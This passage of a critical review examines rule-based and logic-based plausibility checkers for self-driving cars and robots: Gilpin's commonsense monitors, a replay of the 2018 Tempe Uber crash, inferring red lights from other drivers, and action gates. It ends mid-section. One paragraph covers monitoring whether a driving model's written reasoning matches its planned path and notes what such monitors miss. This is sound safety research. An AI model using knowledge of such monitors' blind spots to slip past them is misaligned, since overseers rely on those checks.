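Gilpin tested the monitor on 100 descriptions, 50 that she had labelled reasonable and 50 unreasonable. It judged 82 of them correctly, as Gilpin and Kagal report. The thesis also gives the cause of each of the 18 errors:

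| Gilpin's label | Judged reasonable | Judged unreasonable | Causes of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reasonable | 40 | 10 | 8 ConceptNet, 2 parser |
| 50 unreasonable | 8 | 42 | 6 ConceptNet, 2 parser |

The false alarm rate was 20% and the miss rate 16%. With only 50 sentences of each type, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 11% to 33% for false alarms and 8% to 29% for misses.

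Even the lower end of the range for false alarms would be far too high for a car. If a network made one error in 10,000 descriptions, a monitor with the measured rates would raise about 2,400 false alarms for every error it caught. A better database would help, because ConceptNet caused 14 of the monitor's 18 errors. If every faulty or missing link behind those 14 were repaired, the parser's four errors would remain. The false alarm and miss rates would then be 4% each, which would still mean more than 400 false alarms per error caught.

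These calculations also assume that all of the network's errors are implausible, like the moving mailbox, but many wrong captions describe ordinary scenes. If one wrong caption in ten were implausible, the monitor would catch about 8% of the wrong captions. Nobody knows the real proportion for the networks Gilpin had in mind, because no network produced the test sentences.

Gilpin wrote the sentences and says the use cases behind them came from interviews with potential customers. Gilpin also wrote the rules, so the sentences are likely to use the sort of verbs and objects that the rules were designed for. Real captions fit the rules less well. The thesis shows the parse of one in which a man looks at his cellphone while standing next to a motorcycle. Looking and standing are not among the five physical acts, so the rules have almost nothing to apply to. Captions of people sitting, smiling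 or waiting would have the same problem.

*Reasonable Perception* (Gilpin, Zaman and colleagues, 2018), a related project, also checked people's descriptions, in this case of what they saw in virtual reality. The program classified a description of a white table with a few books on it as reasonable because books are typically found where tables are and tables can be white. It would have accepted the same description even if there were no books on the table.

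### Checking a car's plans

The second version of the monitor can also check a car's plans. It stores every fact as a triple, such as "pedestrian, in path of, car", in a standard web format. Its rules are written in AIR, a language whose reasoner records which rules led to each conclusion. An engineer can move the monitor to a new domain by supplying new facts and rules, without changing the rest of the program.

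The driving rules came from the Massachusetts driver's handbook. A script picked out sentences containing words such as "if" and "because" and turned them into 221 candidate rules, of which Gilpin kept 90. The monitor compares the car's present situation with the car's planned next action.

The test covered all 24 combinations of four traffic light states (red, yellow, green or no light), three actions (go forward, turn or stop) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor's judgments matched Gilpin's labels in every case, but the test gives no evidence about situations that involve anything else. Gilpin expected that a real vehicle would need more complicated rules and that accuracy might fall.

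According to one of the published explanations, going at a yellow light is unreasonable because yellow means "stop if safe", which is inconsistent with going. But a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour cannot stop within five metres, so at that distance it should carry on. The 24 cases include neither speed nor distance, so the monitor could not apply the "if safe" condition, and the test could not penalise it for failing to do so.

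The thesis prints the rule about pedestrians twice, with opposite results. In the main text, a pedestrian in the car's path makes the car compliant with the safe driving policy, and in the appendix it makes the car non-compliant. The main-text version is presumably a misprint, since a program that used it is unlikely to have passed all 24 cases. Because the rule is readable, anyone who compares the two versions can spot the error, which would be impossible if it were spread over the weights of a neural network.

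### Are convincing explanations a sign of correct verdicts?

Gilpin recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the monitor's explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Each person saw 20 explanations about driving plans and 20 about scene descriptions, split equally between "reasonable" and "unreasonable" verdicts. The average rating was 3.94, and no explanation averaged below 3.5. People rated explanations of "reasonable" verdicts slightly higher than explanations of "unreasonable" ones, and explanations about scenes slightly higher than those about driving, but neither difference was statistically significant.

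The instructions may have raised the ratings slightly. They presented a sample explanation, about a cat eating food, as convincing and suggested that most people would rate it 4 or 5.

A more basic problem is that the raters judged the explanations without seeing a scene. They could tell whether a verdict followed sensibly from a scene description, but not whether the description was true. The explanation that a laptop cannot move on its own is just as convincing when the laptop is sliding off the roof of a car. The monitor has then raised a false alarm, and a persuasive explanation makes someone more likely to believe it.

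Explanations help people catch errors when the false premise appears in the text. Someone who reads that a hamburger is an animal will reject the verdict and know where to look for the mistake. Explanations don't help when the error lies in something they omit, such as the distance to a yellow light or the truck under a mailbox, because the reader has to think of the missing fact unprompted.

Gilpin did not report whether correct verdicts received higher ratings than wrong ones, so the study cannot show that a convincing explanation is a sign of a correct verdict. To test this, a study would need to mix correct and incorrect verdicts, let people see the scene or at least learn what happened, and measure how often the explanations led them to accept the correct verdicts and reject the incorrect ones. The average rating of 3.94 supports the more modest conclusion that ordinary people can follow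 the monitor's explanations and mostly find them sensible, which is already useful to an engineer who has to trace a fault.

After tracing a fault, someone still has to correct it. Gilpin (2023) complains in *Accountability Layers* that when a machine's explanation is wrong, people have no way to correct it, as they could with another person. In the hamburger example, a programmer could delete the link between food and animal, but only after someone had noticed the error, and the deletion would repair just one chain in a database with a great many others.

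### What followed

In the 2023 talk *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, Gilpin showed the monitor working with nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving scenes. Its input was the label "adult pedestrian" and the pedestrian's dimensions, about 0.6 by 0.7 by 1.6 metres. The monitor classified the label as reasonable, partly because the size was about right for an adult.

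Checking size as well as words improves on checking words alone. If a network labelled a lamp post as a pedestrian, a height of six metres would expose the error, even though "a pedestrian beside a road" breaks no rule. But the example did not test the monitor on a network's errors, because people had labelled the nuScenes data, and the dimensions came from those labels. The record lists only five laser range-finder readings on this pedestrian, so a car's own sensors would have produced a much rougher estimate of the size.

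The talk also wrote out the rule for movement as a formula. With *x* as the actor and *y* as the place, it is roughly

Animate(*x*) ∧ LocatedNear(*x*, *y*) → Reasonable(*x* moves to *y*)

The formula gives a sufficient condition for a report to be reasonable, so by itself it doesn't imply that reports failing the condition, such as one about a rolling ball, are unreasonable. The monitor flags them only because of an added assumption that any report it cannot show to be reasonable is unreasonable. The axiom about sealed bottles, by contrast, gave a necessary condition, so a report that violated the condition contradicted the axiom directly.

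Gilpin's research group, now at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has since published papers on producing driving rules semi-automatically, on combining a language model with the logic programming language Prolog, and on whether language models can explain themselves (AIEA Lab, *Publications*). The closest successor to the monitor is *Frame-Based Scenes Understanding* (Liu and Gilpin, 2025), which proposes structured representations for perception in autonomous driving. Jamie Macbeth, who worked with Gilpin on the first version of the monitor, has continued to work on conceptual primitives. *Novel Primitive Decompositions for Real-World Physical Reasoning* (Zhou, Duah and Macbeth, 2022) proposes them as a representation for systems that learn language while exploring the world.

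*CAVE* (2025) is a more suitable benchmark, made up of realistic images that each contain something at odds with common sense. It labels how severe and how common each anomaly is. The vision-language models of the time, which take both images and text as input, struggled with it. Gilpin's monitor could attempt it only if a network first described each image, and its result would then depend on whether the description mentioned the anomaly.

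## Cross-checking sensors in a replay of the 2018 Tempe crash

The monitor for scene descriptions used only the vision network's text output. A self-driving car also carries radar and lidar (a laser range-finder), which can both detect an object without identifying it. In a later chapter of the thesis, Gilpin combined several monitors so that evidence from one sensor could correct another. The main example was the 2018 Tempe crash, the first reported case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

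On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg (Fortune, 2018) as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h). An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. It judged that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

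### Changing labels and a lost track

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The software then kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
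| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between staying still and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision expected |

The label mattered because the software used it to predict where an object was going. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the software normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it expected the object to stay where it was. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from the person's speed as long as the label "pedestrian" persisted.

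Each time the software changed the object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Herzberg walked steadily across the road for more than five seconds, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object. A plausibility checker could have caught this with the simple rule that a solid object in almost the same place a tenth of a second later is the same object, whatever its label.

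The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, had given a simpler sequence of labels, from unknown object to vehicle to bicycle. It also put the first detection at about six seconds before impact and reported that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report says an alert did sound, but only 0.2 seconds before impact.

### The second in which the car did not brake

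The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but took no action for one second, because Uber had programmed a delay, called action suppression, for any situation that called for very hard or abrupt braking. The delay was meant to give the software time to check whether the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

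If the hazard was still there after one second, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed, but only if that could prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though the emergency was worse. The preliminary report had described emergency braking simply as not enabled.

Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, estimated from the preliminary report that braking in the last 1.3 seconds could have cut the car's speed from 43 to 24 miles an hour (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*). That would have required nearly full braking from the first instant, but Uber's software limited how quickly braking could build up and needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 metres per second squared. Based on the speeds in the final report, the car was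 about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Braking at once instead of after the delay, but within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to between 30 and 35. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 miles an hour.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking system, with a separate radar and camera, but Uber's modifications switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. The two companies told the NTSB that the radars were likely to interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because even late braking gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10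 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard car of the same model also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable. Real emergencies are rare, so most alarms were likely to be false, and braking hard unnecessarily risks a rear-end collision. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might make technical sense in an experimental system. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with a rule against braking when it could only make a crash less severe, and had removed Volvo's system without replacing all its functions. Uber later phased out the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, so this is weak evidence of how many there would have been at 45.

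### Three monitors and a synthesizer

Gilpin's system, Anomaly Detection through Explanations, uses three monitors. One checks the vision system, one the lidar, and one the car's tactics (its braking, steering and power). Each assesses a symbolic description of its subsystem's output, as the earlier monitor assessed sentences. If the subsystems disagree, another program, the explanation synthesizer, selects which one to rely on. Gilpin modelled the system on human committees, whose members can notice and correct a colleague's bad work.

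The synthesizer settles conflicts by putting the passengers' safety first, then their sense of safety, their comfort, and finally efficiency, such as a short route. The tests used only the first of these priorities, so their order never affected a verdict.

A large moving object close to the car counts as a threat. With *x* for the object and *s* for the state of the scene at one moment, the definition is

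Threat(*x*, *s*) ⇔ Moving(*x*, *s*) ∧ Near(*x*, car, *s*) ∧ Large(*x*, *s*)

where ⇔ means "exactly when". A passenger is safe between one state and the next if the car keeps the same velocity and there is no threat in either state:

Next(*s*, *t*) ∧ Velocity(car, *s*) = Velocity(car, *t*) ∧ ¬∃*x* (Threat(*x*, *s*) ∨ Threat(*x*, *t*)) → Safe(passenger, *s*, *t*)

Here ∨ means "or", and velocity is a rough description such as "fast and straight ahead". The program works backwards from the conclusion that the passenger is safe to a tree of simpler statements, such as "the object is not moving" or "the object is not near". If it cannot establish a statement it needs, it gives that statement as the reason in its explanation.

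These definitions are easy to read and have obvious gaps. They do not count a lorry parked across the road as a threat, because it is not moving, but they do count a car driving normally in the next lane. Whether or not the passenger's car brakes for a pedestrian, the rule cannot show that the passenger is safe, because braking changes the car's velocity and not braking leaves the pedestrian as a threat. The definition can establish that there is a problem in such a situation, but something else has to choose what to do.

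### The replay and its verdict

Gilpin and colleagues rebuilt the Tempe crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The vision monitor received the labels "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object" for the same place. According to *Explanation-based Anomaly Detection* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2020), the lidar and tactics monitors received descriptions of, respectively, a moving object five feet tall and a car that had been moving quickly in a straight line.

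The vision monitor flagged its input as unreasonable because the only link between the three labels in its commonsense data was that such things can be in the same place. It recommended giving the vision system less weight but not ignoring it, since something was evidently there. The lidar monitor classified its input, a large moving object, as reasonable and recommended avoiding the object. The tactics monitor also classified its input as reasonable and recommended continuing.

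Continuing conflicted with the rule about threats, so the synthesizer relied on the lidar. Its explanation began, "The best option is to veer and slow down," and added that the car was going too fast to stop suddenly.

The replay shows that the rules can produce a sensible argument from these inputs, but it is much weaker evidence that the system would have saved Herzberg. The team generated the logs from the preliminary report and repeated the simulated accident three times to check for consistent results. Gilpin supplied the vision labels by hand. CARLA could not simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin added noise to the lidar data to make the object as long as a person with a bicycle.

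The replay also attributed the inconsistent labels to the wrong sensor. In the NTSB's record, the first label came from radar and all the later ones from lidar. Herzberg became visible on the forward camera's video only about two seconds before the impact. If the monitors had received the real labels, the lidar monitor would have reported the inconsistency. That could have led the synthesizer to discount lidar, even though it had been detecting her for five seconds.

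This mistake doesn't invalidate the underlying idea. Although the labels were unreliable, the detections were sound, and a checker could have kept the detections whichever sensor they came from. Uber made much the same change after the crash by programming its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also made the software allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, which was also built by people who knew what had gone wrong, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

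The car probably would have had time to act on a warning. All three labels had appeared by 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 50 metres from Herzberg. Even within Uber's original braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, so the synthesizer's claim that it was going too fast to stop was wrong at that point. That claim reflects a general rule that a fast car should not stop suddenly, which does not account for the distance available.

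The advice to veer could have made things worse because it did not include a direction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's own software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. But she was walking from left to right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

A replay of one crash also cannot measure false alarms. Software may often relabel distant objects as they come closer, and each change could look like the inconsistency that the vision monitor flagged. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Running the synthesizer on recordings of uneventful trips would have shown how often it recommended veering unnecessarily.

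### Altering half the objects in nuScenes

The second experiment did produce error rates. Gilpin used 18,538 annotations from a small version of nuScenes, each giving an object's label, size and position. People had already checked the data, so it contained few mistakes, and the program therefore altered about half the objects in each snapshot at random. It gave some the wrong label and changed the size of others by up to two standard deviations, a limit that kept the new sizes from being absurd.

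In one example, the program relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, and the monitor objected that the cone was too tall. The results below are averages over ten runs. Gilpin gives false alarms and misses as shares of all verdicts. About half the objects were sound and half altered, so doubling those shares gives the rates per sound object and per altered object:

| Setting | Correct verdicts | False alarms, share of all verdicts | Misses, share of all verdicts | False alarms per sound object | Misses per altered object |
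|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| One subsystem always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 3.4% |

Always preferring one subsystem more than halved the misses but slightly increased the false alarms. The safety priority reduced both, which is good evidence that a rule for settling conflicts improves on using the monitors separately.

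The rates are still far too high for a car. If one object in 10,000 had a wrong label or size, a checker with these rates would raise about 990 false alarms for every error it caught. About seven of the 69 labelled objects in one of Gilpin's snapshots would set off false alarms even if every label were right.

The false alarm rate might be lower on unaltered data. With the original labels, the monitor judged all 69 objects in that snapshot reasonable. At a rate of 9.6% per object, with independent errors, this would happen less than once in 1,000 snapshots of that size. Gilpin also says that larger alterations made both false alarms and misses almost disappear, which suggests that some false alarms on unaltered objects were a side effect of the altered ones around them. A run on unaltered data would show whether the rate is lower, but every row of the results comes from data with half the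 objects altered. Even a tenfold reduction would leave about 100 false alarms for each error caught.

The miss rate is hard to generalize for a different reason. Randomly changing a label often produces a mismatch with the object's size, as with the tall traffic cone, but a real network tends to confuse things that look alike. If it mislabels a lamp post as a pedestrian, it may also estimate a pedestrian's height, and the label and size will then agree. On the other hand, some of the size changes in the experiment were so small that missing them would do no harm.

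Gilpin wanted to repeat the test with mistakes made by real object detectors, but most of the best-performing ones on nuScenes were not open source, and the available ones would have needed substantial changes to work with the data. The later conference version, *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles*, presents the explanations as "a debugging language". Given the error rates measured so far, helping engineers examine recorded drives is a more realistic use than taking control of a moving car.

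More recently, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitored whether the reasoning a real driving model writes out agrees with the path it then plans. It scores monitors by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of inconsistencies caught. A perfect monitor scores 1. The frontier language model Opus 5.5 scored 0.61 when given the path only as raw coordinates and 0.82 when also given the path relative to the lane. A much smaller model with the lane information scored 0.71, and every version with that information beat a rule-based monitor.

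The lane information helps because a car following a bend moves sideways relative to its starting direction. In raw coordinates, this can look like a lane change that is missing from the model's reasoning. Across the language models tested, the lane information removed false alarms in 21 different cases. But this kind of monitor only compares the model's outputs with each other, so it will not detect a pedestrian the model has missed.

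## Inferring red lights and obstacles from other drivers

A car can sometimes detect what its own sensors have missed by watching how other drivers react. If low sun hides a traffic light but cars keep crossing the junction from the left, the light is almost certainly red. In a 2013 patent application assigned to Google, *Inferring State of Traffic Signal and Other Aspects of a Vehicle's Environment*, Lombrozo, Teller and Templeton proposed that self-driving cars make this inference. *People as Sensors* (2017) applied the idea to pedestrians, using a driver's actions to infer that someone is standing where the car cannot see.

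*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausibility check for a car's vision network. A logic program compares the network's output with the behaviour of the surrounding traffic and overrules the network when the two conflict.

### Defaults and exceptions

The program's knowledge consists of default rules with exceptions, like the rule that a mailbox stays put unless it is on a truck. Drivers stop at red lights by default, but irresponsible drivers sometimes don't. A simplified rule for inferring a red light might be

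junction ahead ∧ group of cars crossing ∧ not exception → red light

In logic programming, "not" before an exception means the program cannot prove the exception, whereas ¬ means the exception is false. With "not", the program can reach a conclusion without first ruling out every exception. As with Forbus's closed-world assumption, an exception that nobody wrote down or that the camera missed counts as absent. If a police officer is waving the cross traffic through and the network has not detected the officer, the program will infer a red light even if the light is green.

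*AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier project at the same university, gives a rule of this type for speed limits. A small piece of tape can make a network read a 35 mph sign as 85. The rule takes the lower of the limit the network reads and a reasonable speed for the surroundings, unless the place is known to be abnormal. If the reasonable speed in a city is 40, the car stays at 40, which is slightly too fast but much better than 85. The rule can't correct a limit that is read as too low. If the network reads a 65 sign on a highway as 25, the rule chooses 25.

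### From camera images to a red light

Kimbrell and colleagues' system starts with images from six cameras. One network turns them into an overhead map of the surrounding 100 by 100 metres. Another classifies what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as changing lane to the left or turning right at a junction. A third uses only the front camera's image to determine whether a red light applies to the car.

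A clustering algorithm then groups two or more vehicles that began the same action close together within a 20-second window. Kimbrell and colleagues call the group's action a collective behaviour.

The program infers a red light if there is a junction and the vehicle in front has stopped at the light. It also infers one if a group of vehicles is driving straight through the junction and the car is not part of that group. If several vehicles change lane in the same area, with no junction nearby and no other known explanation, the program infers that something is blocking the lane. This rule can reveal an obstacle that a camera cannot detect because it is completely hidden behind a lorry.

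Kimbrell and colleagues trust the group of drivers over the network because so many of them are unlikely to be breaking the law at once. That argument is strong only if the drivers decide independently. But the second driver may be following the first, or both may be obeying a police officer, so a group of two is rather weak evidence.

### Eight recordings of simulated traffic

The tests used CARLA, the same simulator as Gilpin's replay of the Tempe crash. Kimbrell and colleagues recorded traffic in four simulated towns with 100 or 200 other vehicles, sometimes in bad weather. On its own, the network missed the red light in 59% to 95% of the frames that had one.

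The table compares the network alone with the network and logic program combined, over all frames. The paper gives accuracy, precision (the share of red-light reports that were right) and recall (the share of red lights caught). Readers can calculate the first and last columns of percentages from those three figures.

| Town and vehicles | Frames with a red light | Accuracy | Red lights caught | False reports of red, per frame without one |
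|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 | 56% | 48% → 95% | 14% → 99% | 10% → 10% |
| Town 1, 200 | 24% | 76% → 84% | 41% → 73% | 13% → 13% |
| Town 2, 100 | 78% | 24% → 67% | 5% → 66% | 9% → 31% |
| Town 2, 200 | 50% | 51% → 84% | 15% → 94% | 14% → about 25% |
| Town 3, 100 | 56% | 41% → 55% | 5% → 63% | 13% → 56% |
| Town 3, 200 | 81% | 26% → 81% | 10% → 84% | 9% → 30% |
| Town 4, 100 | 68% | 35% → 41% | 8% → 21% | 8% → 18% |
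| Town 4, 200 | 32% | 63% → 69% | 12% → 32% | 13% → 13% |

The 2026 paper reports an accuracy of 85% for the first recording, which is impossible given the precision and recall it lists. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, reports the same precision and recall with an accuracy of 95%, which is consistent with them.

The logic program improved accuracy and detected more red lights in every recording, but in Town 4 with 100 vehicles, the combined system still missed 79% of red lights. The program depends on observing other vehicles, and in three of the four towns it detected more red lights when there was more traffic.

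False alarms increased in five of the eight recordings. In Town 3 with 100 vehicles, the combined system reported a red light in more than half of the frames without one. The 20-second window may be part of the cause, because cars that crossed just before the light changed can still count as evidence afterwards.

False reports of red did not decrease in any recording, so almost all of the program's corrections seem to have changed "no red light" to "red light". That is usually the safer direction, but it makes accuracy a poor measure of the program's reasoning. A program that reported a red light in every frame would have been more accurate than the combined system in three recordings, with 78% against 67% in Town 2, 56% against 55% in Town 3 and 68% against 41% in Town 4, each with 100 vehicles. It would also be useless, because the car would never cross a junction. *Safety Case Templates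 for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests a more practical version, in which a car that knows where to expect a traffic light treats the light as red if it cannot detect it. That version would have been a fairer comparison than the network alone.

Kimbrell and colleagues also scored the logic program by itself, but only on frames with a junction and a collective behaviour. They left out the first few frames after a light turned green, because a group takes time to form. In the first recording, the program was 96% accurate on the remaining frames. The published percentages are consistent with 190 frames, 173 of them with a red light. On those counts, the program missed one red light and reported a red light in 6 of the 17 frames without one, a false alarm rate of about 35%. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a program can have high overall accuracy and still a high false alarm rate.

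The system adopts the logic program's verdict whenever the program and the network disagree, so on frames where the program gives a verdict, the combined system is exactly as accurate as the program. The paper puts the program's accuracy at between 70% and 95%. If the program were right 95% of the time on those frames and the network 99%, adding the program would multiply the errors by five. This contradicts the paper's claim that the approach "will still always show an improvement". The approach improved these results because the network was so inaccurate.

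### A perfect score on obstructions

In four further recordings, a stopped vehicle blocked a lane. The network alone detected it in 23% to 93% of frames, depending on how often other traffic hid it, while the combined system detected it in every frame.

But every frame contained an obstruction, and every recording contained a collective lane change. A program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%, so the test could not measure false alarms. In ordinary traffic, several drivers may change lane together to reach an exit, pass a slow lorry or make room for an ambulance. The result does show that the rule can detect an obstacle the camera cannot see, if other drivers have already moved around it.

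### Calling the program only when the network is uncertain

Running the logic program on every frame takes computing time, so Kimbrell and colleagues also tested a mode that runs it only when the network is uncertain. The network produces a number α for each possible answer, which represents the evidence for that answer. With *C* possible answers and *S* as the sum of their evidence, the two measures of uncertainty are

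*u*₁ = −(largest α) / *S*

*u*₂ = *C* / *S*

The first measure, *u*₁, is high when the evidence is divided between answers, for instance because the image is noisy, and the second, *u*₂, is high when there is little evidence for any answer, as with an object the network never saw in training. Suppose the evidence is 18 for "no red light" and 2 for "red light". Then *u*₁ is −0.9 and *u*₂ is 0.1, so the network is confident. If the evidence is instead 1.2 and 0.8, *u*₁ rises to −0.6 and *u*₂ to 1, and the system would probably call the program.

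If the light in the first case is actually red, the network is confidently wrong, and the system does not call the program even if a dozen cars are crossing in front. This mode therefore makes the checker less independent, because the network's estimate of its own reliability determines whether the check runs.

The traffic-light test could not reveal much about this weakness. Kimbrell and colleagues added noise to the light detector to make it uncertain, so many of its errors were the kind this mode is designed to find. Across four recordings, accuracy rose from 61–79% to 83–96%, and false reports of red did not increase. That is encouraging, but judging from the percentages, the recordings contained only about 56 frames without a red light.

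The obstacle test used animals, which were absent from the network's training data. The network alone detected none. The combined system detected them in 29% of the relevant frames in one town and 33% in the other, consistent with 2 of 7 and 2 of 6 frames. It raised no false alarms in roughly 185 frames without an animal, which makes this a better test than the one with stopped vehicles. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the misses to the uncertainty estimate, which did not always trigger the program. They also write that the program used the uncertainty value to identify the animals, so it is unclear how much the other drivers' behaviour contributed.

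The paper's stated goal is perception with 100% accuracy, leading to a car that can drive anywhere without human help. Kimbrell and colleagues write that their research "proves that this is indeed possible", but their results don't support this. The experiments covered two kinds of perceptual error in a simulator, and the combined system still missed most of the animals and, in one town, most of the red lights. A more defensible conclusion is that other drivers' behaviour contains useful information that a weak light detector lacks.

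### Evidence from real traffic

Parr, Khatri and colleagues (2021), in *Agent-Aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the same idea on 21 scenarios recorded on real streets. Their program combines the probability of each light state given the camera image with the probability that drivers would behave as they did, so neither source overrules the other. With the light hidden throughout, the program was right 74% of the time. With the light hidden for the first 80% of each scenario, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 41% for a method that used only the light. With nothing artificially hidden, the program was right 90% of the time and the light-only method 88%.

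In one scenario, glare hid a light for nine seconds. The light turned green two seconds into the glare, but the first driver took two more seconds to react, so any inference from the drivers' behavior had to be at least two seconds late. Parr and colleagues tracked the other vehicles with lidar, which glare does not affect. Kimbrell and colleagues used cameras for both the light and the vehicles, so heavy rain could degrade both.

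The method is probably most useful for correcting recorded data, where delay matters little. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) used vehicle movements to label the lights in a large driving dataset and recovered 5.2 times as many light states as a standard detector. In *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) overruled a recorded light only when the evidence from nearby vehicles exceeded a confidence threshold. They ignored cars turning right, since American drivers are often allowed to turn right on red.

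Yan and colleagues inferred 96% to 98% of traffic light states correctly in simulation, where the true states were known. In the real data, the share of nine-second scenes in which a vehicle appeared to run a red light fell from 15.7% to 2.9%. This drop is partly circular because the method chooses light states that agree with the vehicles' movements. The method also uses one second of future movement, which a monitor in a moving car does not have.

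### When the other drivers are wrong

*Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* (2023) lists situations where vehicles' movements do not match the lights, such as police directing traffic, drivers running a red light, and flashing red lights, which drivers treat as stop signs. It also reports three scenes in a public dataset where the detector classified every light for the straight lanes as red while vehicles in all lanes drove through. The movements alone do not show whether the detector or the drivers were wrong.

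Wrongly inferring a green light is more dangerous than wrongly inferring a red one, because the car may drive into cross traffic rather than just stop unnecessarily. In one of the examples that Kimbrell and colleagues use to motivate their work, a driver sees a group of vehicles fail to stop at what looks like a stop sign and concludes that it probably isn't one. This inference carries the more dangerous kind of risk, because if the others are ignoring a real stop sign, a car that reasons this way will ignore it too.

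A designer can reduce this risk by letting other drivers' behaviour make the car more cautious but never less, so that it could change "no red light" to "red light" but not the reverse. But a car whose detector wrongly reported a red light would then stay put while everyone else drove on, so it would need another way to resolve the conflict, such as asking a person. Other drivers' behaviour would also be weaker evidence if the surrounding cars were driverless and used the same light detector, because they might all make the same mistake.

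### Other logic programs for driving

*Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) also uses logic to reason about things a camera cannot see, but without relying on other drivers' judgment. When an object disappears, the program searches for the best explanation. If a car passes behind a bus and the detector loses it, the program infers that the bus is hiding the car and keeps the car's track open. It can then predict where the car will reappear and warn if that is in front of the self-driving vehicle.

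They tested the program on 8,008 frames from KITTI, a collection of real driving recordings. These are the results for cars:

| | Without the reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detections | 11,182 | 10,439 |
| False detections | 785 | 1,311 |
| Identity switches | 1,097 | 165 |
| Tracking accuracy | 45.7% | 50.5% |

An identity switch occurs when the tracker confuses one object with another or treats a known object as new. The program prevented 85% of these errors, which are similar to the repeated loss of Herzberg's track in Tempe. But false detections rose by two-thirds, perhaps because the program sometimes kept tracking an object that was no longer there. The program could also be too slow for a crowded street. On artificial data, its reasoning step handled about 32 frames a second with 10 objects but only two with 50.

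AUTO-DISCERN gives logic a much larger role, because its rules choose the car's actions. Kothawade and colleagues wrote 35 rules, such as braking for an object in the lane within stopping distance. The program can print the rules and facts that led to each decision. They argue that it will never make a wrong decision if its rules and inputs are correct, but a perception checker is meant to catch incorrect inputs. Their tests on KITTI used hand-labelled scenes, and the only figures they report are running times. The slowest frame took 873 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 12 metres.

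Kimbrell and colleagues call those tests ad hoc and consider a checking layer more practical because it does not need rules for every driving decision. They also cite a 2024 system by Lorenz Klampfl and Franz Wotawa, who helped develop the water tank monitor. The system uses logic programming to compare a vehicle's actual and predicted behaviour, so it checks the car's actions as well as its perception.

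## Symbolic gates on robot actions

A robot can perceive a kitchen correctly and still do something foolish in it, such as setting a stack of plates down on top of a cup. To prevent this, a program has to check the action as well as the perceived scene. A gate is a program that sits between the policy and the motors and examines each proposed action before the robot carries it out. If *s* is the state of the world and *a* is the proposed action, then

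gate(*s*, *a*) = *a*, *a*′ or refusal

where *a*′ is a safer version of *a*. The robot system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) has a gate of this kind for driving its base. The gate measures the free distance in four directions, shortens any straight move that is too long, and blocks navigation when no direction is free.

### Setting down a stack of plates

Suppose a household robot is holding a stack of plates and its policy proposes to put them on the counter. A gate might use this rule:

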